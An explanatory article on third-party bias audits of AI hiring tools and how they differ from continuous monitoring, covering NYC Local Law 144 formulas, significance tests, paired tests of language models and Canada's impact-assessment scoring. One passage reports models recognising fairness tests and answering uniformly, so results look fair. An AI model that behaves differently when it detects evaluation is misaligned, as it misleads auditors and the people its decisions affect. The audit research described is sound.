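# Third-party audits of AI systems for bias and legal conformity, and how they differ from continuous monitoring

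## What an audit is, what monitoring is, and who counts as a third party

In a third-party audit, a body that neither built nor uses an AI system assesses it against a stated standard and reaches a finding. The standard can be a law, a technical norm or an agreed measure of fairness. In a bias audit, the auditor measures whether the system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people, such as men and women. Continuous monitoring is repeated, mostly automated measurement of a system for as long as it is in use, with thresholds that trigger action.

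Legislators have begun to require both audits and monitoring. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), New York City has required employers since July 2023 to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use for hiring, and the European Union's AI Act requires an assessment of high-risk systems and monitoring once they are on the market.

### One tool and the people who could examine it

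In a hypothetical example, a software company builds a CV-screening tool around a large language model that it rents from a second company. The tool sends the model each CV and the job description, and the model returns a score from 0 to 100. A supermarket chain buys the tool, sets a cut-off of 70 and tells its recruiters to read only the CVs that score higher. An applicant submits her CV on Monday and receives a rejection on Tuesday. The software company is the provider because it develops and supplies the tool. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the tool to make or support decisions.

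The company that owns the language model can inspect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, but does not know what cut-off a supermarket has chosen. The provider knows the instructions sent with each CV and can run thousands of test CVs before the first sale, though it may never learn who was hired. The supermarket has the real applicants' details and scores, perhaps including their sex and ethnicity, but cannot inspect how the tool works. A rejected applicant knows only their own result. Outsiders can examine the system at several points. A researcher who buys access can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, a regulator may be able to demand records, and a hired auditor can see whatever the contract allows.

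The result of the examination can depend on where in this chain it happens. Suppose the provider tests the tool with a cut-off of 50 and finds that men and women pass at equal rates. At 70, the same scores might let through far more men, so the provider's test, though sound, doesn't describe the supermarket's use. The impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, can therefore differ for every customer.

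### Who counts as a third party

The usual labels come from product testing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international standards bodies, sorts assessors by their relation to the thing they assess. A first party provides it. A second party has a "user interest" in it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. If the provider's engineers test the CV tool, or a consultant tests it under the provider's control, that is first-party work. If the supermarket tests the tool before buying it, that is second-party work. The glossary also lists consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users.

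Writers on AI tend to define a third party differently. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, a US civil-liberties nonprofit), reports a common division in which a second party is any reviewer with a contract with the company under review, and a third party is a more independent reviewer. So an audit firm that the provider pays but does not control is a third party by the ISO/IEC definition and a second party in much of the AI literature. Bogen adds that the boundary is blurry in practice, and suggests looking at what the company controls, including whether it chooses which systems the auditor examines and which questions the auditor may ask, and whether it can withhold the findings. Another question is whether the auditor hopes to keep the company as a client.

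ISO/IEC distinguish impartiality (objectivity about the outcome) from independence (freedom from another's control). An auditor can have one without the other. For example, a software company may have no control over its audit firm, but the firm may still be less objective because it wants next year's contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, calls for disclosure of auditors' financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and company, and new ways of paying auditors that depend less on the companies they audit.

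In New York, the employer both uses the tool and commissions the audit. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside body that acts for a user and under the user's control performs a second-party assessment. The New York auditor is therefore a third party only if the employer does not control its work after hiring it.

### Audit, evaluation, certification, conformity assessment

ISO/IEC define an audit as a process of gathering relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively "to determine the extent to which specified requirements are fulfilled". The requirements must be set first so that the auditor knows what information to gather. Evaluation is a broader term, which Brundage and colleagues use for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation behind it. A researcher who reports that the CV tool scores women two points lower has evaluated it,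 but an auditor also has to say whether that gap is too large and which requirement sets the limit.

In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, both sides could be right about the same data because nobody had settled the rule and they were checking different requirements. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute. Journalists at ProPublica found that the tool's false alarms affected Black and white defendants unequally. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in each group.

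Conformity assessment is the widest of these terms and covers any demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, whether by testing, inspection, audit or other means. The assessor does not have to be an outsider. When a provider assesses its own tool and states that it conforms, ISO/IEC call the statement a declaration. When a third party issues the statement, it is a certification, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* page describes as written assurance from an independent body. An audit does not always lead to a certificate, and a certificate does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee.

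The same glossary distinguishes verification, which confirms a claim about past events, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A bias audit based on data from last year's applicants is verification. An employer who relies on that audit to keep using the tool is treating it as validation, which requires a separate argument.

### What the auditor gets to see

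How much an audit can find depends on the auditor's access, which is the main argument of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024). An auditor who can see only the CV tool's outputs ("black-box" access) can submit invented CVs and compare the scores. This can show that changing the name changes the score, but it reveals nothing about the people who actually applied.

Data and logs fill that gap. With the supermarket's records, the auditor can calculate how many men and women passed each month and see which version of the tool scored them. Access to model internals ("white-box" access) lets the auditor examine the weights and the computations inside the model, and sometimes retrain it. This helps the auditor find out why a score changes. The provider of a tool built on a rented model often cannot grant this access, because the weights belong to someone else. Access to company documents and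 staff can help the auditor learn from test reports, minutes and interviews whether the provider knew of a problem, and whether anyone tests the tool before an update goes out.

According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, researchers, civil-society groups and users see only the outputs, and trusted third-party auditors have a level of access between the two. People with less stake in a favorable result therefore tend to have less access to the system.

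Access also determines how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues grade this in four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, a small team spends a few weeks on one system and relies heavily on what the company tells it. At the second, auditors work for months, mostly from evidence they gather themselves, and check that the model they examined is the one the company runs. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only the fourth is meant to rule out serious deception by the company. The proposal's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level and $1 million or more for the second. Those figures are for frontier AI companies. An audit of a CV tool is much smaller, but it also raises the question of whether the audited version is the deployed one.

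Companies sometimes have good reasons to refuse access, because weights and training data are trade secrets or contain personal data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a company prove, for example, that an approved model produced a given score without revealing the model. The paper cites Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests than on the road, to show why auditors should want such proof.

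### Audit and monitoring side by side

| | Third-party audit | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | A body outside both provider and deployer | Usually the provider or deployer, largely with software |
| When | On one date, or looking back over a set period | Throughout the system's use |
| On what object | A particular version, with particular data and settings | Whatever version is running, including one that changed unannounced |
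| With what evidence | Tests, records, documents and interviews, which a person weighs against a standard | A limited set of measurements from live inputs, outputs and, where available, outcomes |
| What follows from a bad result | An adverse finding or a refused certificate; the client, customers or a regulator must then act | An alert; the operator investigates, restores an earlier version or switches the system off |

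Suppose the auditor of the CV tool reports in March, and in June the language-model company changes its model in a way that lowers women's scores. The audit ended too early to catch the change, but a monitor that tracks pass rates could detect it once the tool has scored enough applicants. However, the monitor can't show that the tool rejects disabled applicants if nobody records disability. An auditor can also question whether the score has anything to do with being good at the job, which a monitor can't do. And an alert from the monitor doesn't require the company to tell anyone outside it about the problem.

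In practice, the field does not separate auditing from monitoring as neatly as the table does. Vadlamani and colleagues use "auditing" for the ongoing statistical monitoring of deployed systems, and Brundage and colleagues include automated monitoring in their description of a mature audit regime. An outside body can also run a monitor if a client grants it a standing connection to the system.

### The forms in between

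The simplest intermediate form is the yearly re-audit. In New York, an audit serves as evidence for up to a year. Twelve months is convenient for administrators, but a language model won't necessarily stay the same for that long.

A re-audit can instead follow a change. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) models this on the aviation standard DO-330, which sets out the events that require a software tool to be qualified again. The paper recommends that AI governance documents state which events end their validity, the maximum interval between reviews even if no such event occurs, and who is responsible for starting a review. It finds no current AI instrument that does all this and calls the default "implicit permanent validity". That label doesn't quite fit New York's rule, which does set an interval. Brundage and colleagues would reassess things that change slowly, such as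 a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. They would also reassess after new releases and serious incidents, and monitor the running system's behaviour continuously.

Accountants have a third form, assurance over a period. In the United States they issue SOC 2 reports on companies that run services for others, covering the controls (rules and routines) that protect matters such as security and privacy. A Type I report concerns a single date and does not test whether the controls worked in operation, as Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* explains. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a statement on the US Department of Labor's website, the auditor in a Type II report must give an opinion on whether the controls "operated effectively throughout the specified period". The period is commonly twelve months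 and can run from six to eighteen. After a merger or similar upheaval, some companies start again with a Type I report.

For the CV tool, a Type I report might state that on 1 March the provider had a rule against releasing any update without a bias test. A Type II report might state that the auditor sampled a year's updates and found that the provider had run the test before each one. The Type II report is more useful, but it also describes only the past, and it concerns the provider's routines, so the bias test itself could still be poor.

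The accounting precedent has problems too. In 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating SOC 2 evidence and steering customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper scrutiny. Delve denies this and says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name.

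Continuous auditing dates back to at least 1991, when *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018) was first published. The paper describes a system from AT&T Bell Laboratories that drew key measurements from large paperless systems onto an auditor's workstation. AT&T's internal auditors used it, so in ISO/IEC terms the auditing was a first-party activity. Later proposals for AI also place the continuous audit inside the organisation that operates the system. Facchini objects that when the organisation rents its model, this gives the audit to a party that neither makes changes to the model nor sees them happen.

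### How long, and for which uses

Facchini defines the temporal validity of an audit result as "the period over which the result ..." of what the audited model returns when a customer calls it by name. Validity is thus a property of the result, so even an impeccable audit can produce a result that is valid only briefly. If the supermarket's provider ran a model on its own machines and left it alone, the result might stay valid for years, provided the applicants didn't change much either. If the provider rents the model, someone else decides whether and when it changes.

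An audit's result is also limited to the use it tested. A finding about cashiers at a cut-off of 70 may not hold for accountants, even on the same day. Bogen asks auditors to disclose which version they examined and what they assumed. With that information, plus the dates, the data and the cut-off, a reader can at least tell when a result no longer applies. How soon results usually stop applying, and how well they apply to other uses, are empirical questions.

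## How a bias audit is carried out

New York City's bias-audit law, Local Law 144, covers hiring and promotion and has a written audit procedure that includes the formulas. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out which groups the auditor must compare, which data the audit may use and what the employer must publish. An auditor not working under such a law follows much the same steps but has more freedom at each one.

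### Fixing the scope and the version

The auditor first records what the audit will cover. For the supermarket's CV tool, this is the provider's software, the instructions sent with each CV, the dated version of the rented language model, the cut-off of 70 and the jobs concerned.

The auditor also has to check whether the law covers the tool. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The supermarket's tool is covered because recruiters never open a low-scoring CV. It would not be covered if they read every CV and gave the score little weight.

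The auditor must not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, or hold a material financial interest in either.

The rules do not specify what period or area the data should cover. BNH.AI, a firm that carried out some of the first such audits, describes this problem in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Either one or three years of applications may be reasonable. An audit of jobs in New York may need to include applicants from neighbouring states.

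Audit data from a longer period covers more applicants, which makes the figures more certain. But if the language model changed twice in three years, the selection rate is an average over three versions, and the employer now uses only one of them. The employer has to publish the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool, but not the model version.

### Choosing the groups

New York takes its categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large US employers report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The auditor compares two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, and their fourteen combinations. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the list omits age and disability. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports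 that the EEOC voted on 8 December 2026 to end the EEO-1 reports, so the list may need a new legal basis.

Comparing intersectional groups, which combine categories such as race and sex, can reveal gaps that don't appear when each category is examined separately. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a tool selects 60 white women, 60 Black men, 40 white men and 40 Black women. Men and women then have the same selection rate of 50%, and so do Black and white applicants. But the selection rate for Black women is 40%, two-thirds of the 60% rate for white women.

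Intersectional groups are often small, and a rate based on a handful of people is unreliable. The rules therefore let the auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission, and the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

A percentage is an odd choice for this limit, since the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people used to calculate it. A group of 1,900 in a dataset of 100,000 applicants falls below 2%, although it is large enough for a precise estimate, while a group of five in a dataset of 200 is above the limit. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) set a minimum number instead, analysing only jobs in which at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

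### Obtaining the data

Historical data come from the tool's use on applicants or employees. The rules define test data as any other data, including synthetic data such as invented CVs. An employer that has used a tool for three years and has enough records cannot rely on test data. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on test data or on other employers' records. If an audit uses test data, the summary must explain why and describe how the auditor obtained them.

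An employer may also pool its records with those of other customers of the same provider. It must contribute its own records if it has any, but BNH.AI's auditors note that the rules set no minimum share. Suppose the supermarket's tool selects 100 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women, an impact ratio of 0.5. The other customers together have 2,000 male and 2,000 female applicants and select half of each. In the pooled data, 50% of men and 47.7% of women are selected, so the ratio rises to 0.95. Every customer, including the supermarket, can publish that figure. Pooling different jobs can also hide disparities. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in individual jobs that did not show in one vendor's overall figures.

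The auditor then has to match each score to the applicant's sex and ethnicity. The provider often stores the scores while the employer holds the personal details, and Local Law 144 does not oblige the provider to cooperate. Many applicants decline to state their sex or ethnicity, which can distort the result. On this point, the rules require only that the auditor report how many people fall into an unknown category.

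Repeat applicants can also skew the data. One person may have applied for dozens of jobs at the same company, so if the auditor counts every application, a few people can distort the results. But removing the repeats by hand can look like cherry-picking.

### Choosing the measure and computing it

Under the rules, if a tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group. If a tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates the impact ratio the same way for both kinds of tool.

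selection rate = people selected in the group ÷ people considered in the group

scoring rate = people in the group with a score above the overall median ÷ people scored in the group

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

The scoring rate can miss a disparity when the employer's cut-off is far from the median. Suppose the supermarket's tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and the median is 55. Fifty men and fifty women score above 55, so the impact ratio is 1. But only applicants who score above 70 reach a recruiter, and only 30 men and 15 women do. The impact ratio based on selection rates is 0.5. An auditor who knows the cut-off should therefore treat this tool as one that selects applicants.

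Some tools fit neither description, such as one that labels applicants green, amber or red without giving a number. If it marks 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women green, and another 30 men and 40 women amber, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.67 when only green counts as selected, and 1 when amber counts too. Whether amber counts should depend on what recruiters do with that group.

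The usual benchmark for an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from the federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* of 1978. Federal agencies have generally taken a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although the EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues report. Local Law 144 requires the auditor to calculate the ratio but sets no minimum passing ratio.

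The four-fifths rule's federal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, an article on a British HR news site, reports that the EEOC voted on 8 December to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, but that employers can still be liable under Title VII for practices with a disparate impact. New York City's own rules contain the formulas, so an auditor there still has to calculate the ratios.

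The same gap in selection rates can also produce very different impact ratios, depending on how high the rates are. If a tool passes 2% of men and 1% of women, the ratio is 0.5. If it passes 99% of men and 98% of women, the ratio is 0.99, although the tool rejects women twice as often as men. This is one reason to publish the selection rates and the numbers of people alongside the ratio.

### Testing for significance

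Even a tool that treats two groups alike will rarely select exactly the same share of each. The auditor therefore needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. Bommasani and colleagues use the pooled two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap with the variation to be expected if both groups had the same underlying selection rate:

z = (sA − sB) ÷ √[ p × (1 − p) × (1/nA + 1/nB) ]

Here sA and sB are the selection rates of groups A and B, nA and nB are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If there were no real difference, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur about one time in twenty. Following EEOC guidance, Bommasani and colleagues count a gap as adverse impact only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

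Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A (50%) and 76 of 200 from group B (38%). The pooled selection rate is 576 ÷ 1,200, or 0.48. The standard error of the difference is 0.0387, so the gap of 0.12 is about 3.1 standard errors. If group B had only 50 applicants and the tool selected 19, its selection rate would still be 38%.

| | Group B has 200 applicants | Group B has 50 applicants |
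|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Selected from group B | 76 of 200 (38%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| z | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 5 to 19 points | −2 to 26 points |

With 200 applicants in group B, the auditor can conclude that the tool selected group B at 76% of group A's rate, that chance is an unlikely explanation, and that the result meets both conditions for adverse impact. This evidence doesn't establish that the employer broke the law or that the tool responds to group membership itself. The tool may instead reward a qualification that fewer people in group B have. The National Law Review explains that, under the federal guidelines, an employer could defend such a tool by showing that it was job-related and consistent with business necessity.

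With 50 applicants, the auditor can report the ratio of 0.76 but has to add that the data do not rule out chance. The auditor should not report that the tool is free of bias, because the confidence interval is too wide to support that conclusion. It runs from a small advantage for group B to a disadvantage of 26 points. At the same selection rates, z would reach 1.96 with a little over 70 applicants in group B, so the sensible next step is to collect more data.

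New York's rules do not require a significance test. They allow test data when there are too few historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", but do not define the phrase. In the city's own worked example, the tool selects 215 of 412 white men, the group with the highest rate. The only intersectional group with an impact ratio below 0.8 is Native American women, at 0.789, with 7 of 17 selected. One more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The z-score is roughly 0.9, so chance could easily explain the gap. Black men have a ratio of 0.806, with 95 of 226 selected, and a z-score of about 2.5. A reader who looks only for ratios below 0.8 would therefore flag the gap for Native American women and miss the better-supported gap for Black men.

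An auditor who tests many groups will also find some gaps by chance. Comparing thirteen intersectional groups with the most selected one, each at the 5% significance level, would give about an even chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons were independent. They are not quite independent because they share a reference group. That group's selection rate may be high partly by chance, which would lower every other group's ratio. Auditors can use a stricter threshold when they make many comparisons, but they will then miss more real gaps.

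### Reporting

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary in the employment section of its website. The summary covers the source of the data, the number of people in unknown categories and, for every group, the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio. It must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. BNH.AI's auditors expect regulators and others to judge poor results by the four-fifths rule anyway, and some employers may choose to publish an explanation with the figures.

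### Measures that count errors

Selection rates do not measure whether the tool judged applicants correctly. If the auditor has some way of knowing which applicants would have done the job well, they can calculate three further measures. The true-positive rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it passes. Precision is the share of passed applicants who are suitable. When groups differ in their base rates (their shares of suitable applicants), a tool that makes mistakes generally cannot have all three measures equal across groups, even though it seems fair to require equality on each.

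In this example, each of two groups has 100 applicants. In group A 50 are suitable, and in group B 20 are. The tool passes 40 suitable and 10 unsuitable applicants from group A. The table shows three ways it could treat group B.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal precision | Group B, equal selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people passed | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
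| Unsuitable people passed | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 | 4 of 80 | 30 of 80 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% | 37.5% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 20% | 50% |

With equal error rates, 80% of the people the tool passes from group A are suitable, compared with only 50% of those from group B. The impact ratio is 0.64, well below four-fifths. To raise this share, called precision, to 80% in group B while still passing 16 suitable people from that group, the tool can pass only 4 unsuitable ones. An unsuitable applicant from group A is then four times as likely to pass as one from group B, and the impact ratio falls to 0.4. If the tool has to pass 50 people from each group, precision in group B cannot exceed 40%, even if every suitable person passes.

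The conflict follows from the definition of precision:

precision = (true-positive rate × base rate) ÷ [true-positive rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

If both error rates are equal across groups but base rates differ, precision must differ too, except in extreme cases, such as a tool that never passes an unsuitable person. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but as long as some remain, someone has to choose which measure matters most. In the dispute over the COMPAS reoffending scores, calibration roughly corresponded to equal precision, and the complaint about false alarms concerned false-positive rates.

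In hiring, the auditor usually can't calculate these measures in full, because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Precision requires performance data only on those who passed, but the two error rates require it for everyone. The base rates are also open to dispute. If managers rate group B's work unfairly, fewer people in group B will appear suitable, and a tool can then look accurate because it repeats the managers' judgement. Selection rates avoid this problem because they use only application records, but they don't show whether the groups differed in ways that matter for the job.

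### Paired tests for language models

An auditor can run an experiment on a language model called a paired test. The auditor writes and submits two profiles that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name, so a consistent gap in the answers must come from that signal.

Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, an impact ratio of about 0.67. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large firms found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

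Gao and colleagues repeated the design with fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and built four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The researchers gave each model one profile at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

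Most pairs carry no information about bias because both candidates get the same answer. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs in which the answers differ:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate gets a "yes", and c is the number in which only the Black-named candidate does. A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives a χ² of about 186. The difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

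No later model significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the testing of fourteen models. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers shape models' behaviour after the initial training on text. Their explanation is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine the training itself. Their results show that a paired test of one model provides little information about another, even from the same developer. Repeated paired tests can also show whether results change over time.

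These gaps are small by the four-fifths rule. If a model selects 50% of one group and 47% of another, the impact ratio is 0.94. Paired tests can detect such differences because the two candidates in each pair are otherwise identical and the auditor can create as many pairs as the budget allows.

The design of the test can influence the result as much as the applicants' names do. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates side by side. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction. In the rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, which was at least comparable to any effect of the names.

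The models also tended to detect that they were being tested. When shown the earlier request to rank otherwise identical candidates, they described it as a check for fairness or bias 89% of the time. They always ranked such candidates as equal, but they also did so when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties are poor evidence of fairness. Vohra and Ravikiran concealed the purpose of the test much better by mixing profiles of different quality and balancing the names across them.

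One study recommends testing in several formats and adding a disparity of known size to the data, called a planted control, to check that the method can detect it. Its analysis measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. The study also recommends checking that each group's names appear on comparable applications. In one part of the study, an apparent gap of 0.32 points shrank to 0.01 once that comparison was made properly.

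Both studies included the Chinese model Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions across their five models combined. The results are compatible, since an average can hide one model's gap and Vohra and Ravikiran used only twelve basic CVs. Still, an employer's answer would have depended on which test it commissioned. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that "an audit certifies the interface and wording it tests." For the supermarket, the auditor should therefore send the pairs through the complete CV tool, with the provider's instructions and the cut-off of 70, rather than put their own question to the language model.

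A paired test can also miss disparities that a comparison of selection rates would show. Suppose the CV tool marks people down for gaps in employment, and more women than men have taken time off to care for children. Changing "Emma" to "Daniel" on the same CV would leave the score unchanged, so the tool would pass the paired test, but it would still select women at a lower rate among real applicants. Names are also an imperfect signal of race, since they can suggest social class too, and a model might react differently to dialect or a photograph than to a name.

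## How risk scores and compliance maps are produced

A bias audit gives a separate figure for each group, but managers and regulators often want a shorter summary. A risk score combines answers or test results into one number or level that rates how risky a system is. A compliance map links each legal requirement to the evidence that a system meets it. Organisations mostly use scores to decide how much scrutiny a system needs, and maps to find requirements that nobody has dealt with yet.

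### Likelihood times severity

In the simplest scoring method, an assessor lists what could go wrong, rates the likelihood and severity of each risk from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two ratings. Suppose the assessor of the supermarket's CV tool considers two risks. The tool might misread CVs with unusual layouts, which the assessor rates as unlikely (2) and moderately severe (3). It might also reject nearly everyone from one ethnic group, which the assessor rates as very unlikely (1) but extremely severe (5). The scores are 6 and 5, so the layout problem gets attention first.

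Multiplication makes sense when both numbers are quantities. A 10% chance of wrongly rejecting 200 people gives an expected 20 wrongful rejections. But severity ratings are usually ordinal, meaning they rank harms without measuring the distance between them. The assessor could just as well number the five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 without changing their order. The layout problem would then score 8 and the ethnic discrimination 16, which would swap their priorities without any new information about the tool.

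Better data won't always solve this. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, points out that nobody can measure the discriminatory effect of a credit-scoring system as exactly as a sensor measures temperature. Mantelero still accepts ordinal scales running from low to very high, because they let assessors compare situations. Assessors can use such scales without arithmetic by deciding in advance which pairs of ratings count as high risk.

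A company with many risks or systems also has to combine the scores. RiskVision's *Risk Score Calculation Methods*, a software manual, gives an example with scores of 6, 6, 5, 6 and 9, in which the 9 has half weight. The weighted scores add up to 27.5, and dividing by five gives 5.5. That average is lower than four of the five scores and doesn't show that one of them was a 9. The manual's alternative, the "high water mark", uses the highest score, so the result here would be 9. However, this method gives a company with one serious problem the same score as a company with five.

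### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

In a weighted questionnaire, each answer earns points and the total determines the risk level. Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete one, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of up to 169, and the mitigation answers add up to a mitigation score of up to 77.

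The table gives the maximum for each risk area and the points of an invented project.

| Risk area | Maximum points | Invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 34 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 98 |

The project's raw score is 58% of the maximum. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75% and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%. The project therefore starts at Level III.

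The department then compares its mitigation score with the maximum of 77 points. If it has earned at least 80% of the maximum, which requires 62 points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise, the raw score stands.

with 61 mitigation points: 98 ÷ 169 = 58.0%, Level III

with 62 mitigation points: 98 × 0.85 = 83.3, and 83.3 ÷ 169 = 49.3%, Level II

One mitigation point thus removes 14.7 risk points and lowers the level. Any project with a raw score between 51% and almost 59% can drop from Level III to Level II in this way. The safeguards the government requires depend on the level. Higher levels can require a different type of peer review and more human involvement in decisions. A Level II form from 2023 states, "Decisions may be rendered without direct human involvement."

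A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. It must also review its answers on a schedule and update them when the system's functions or scope change. Adding the safeguards required for a level does not by itself lower that level, and the department would have to complete a new assessment.

### What the points measure

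The Secretariat's description gives no reason for choosing 80% or 15%. The deduction also applies to the whole raw score, whichever risks the department has reduced. A department could earn most of its mitigation points with privacy measures and audit trails, and the deduction would still reduce the points it received for risks to equality. In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a form for a system that sorted old unemployment-benefit claims, a documented process for testing data for bias earned two points, and keeping a log of staff overrides earned one. The officials did not have to report the results of the bias tests.

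Officials set the points for each question by judging how much it matters relative to the others, according to the team in charge, as reported in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024). That may be unavoidable, but it produces some strange results. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers tools that Canada's immigration department uses to sort work-permit applications and confirm that some applicants are eligible. The raw score was 52, including 4 points for connecting to other IT systems and 1 for effects on people's rights and freedoms. Questions about data contributed 22 points, while the five questions about effects on rights, equality and privacy, health, economic interests and the environment contributed 5 in total.

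The officials had answered "little to no impact" to all five, although they had also said that the stakes of the decisions were very high. They explained that the tools can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse anyone, and that officers make the final decisions. This is a reasonable argument about the tools, but the question was about the effects of the decision, and applicants whom the tools do not approve still have to wait for an officer.

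A sum can hide one severe effect, just as an average can. The tools scored 52 points on the form, or 41%, which put them at Level II. That percentage fits a maximum raw score of 126, the maximum in an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scoring tool. The question on rights had four possible answers, so "very high impact" was probably worth 4 points. Choosing it would have raised the total to 55, or 44%, which is still Level II.

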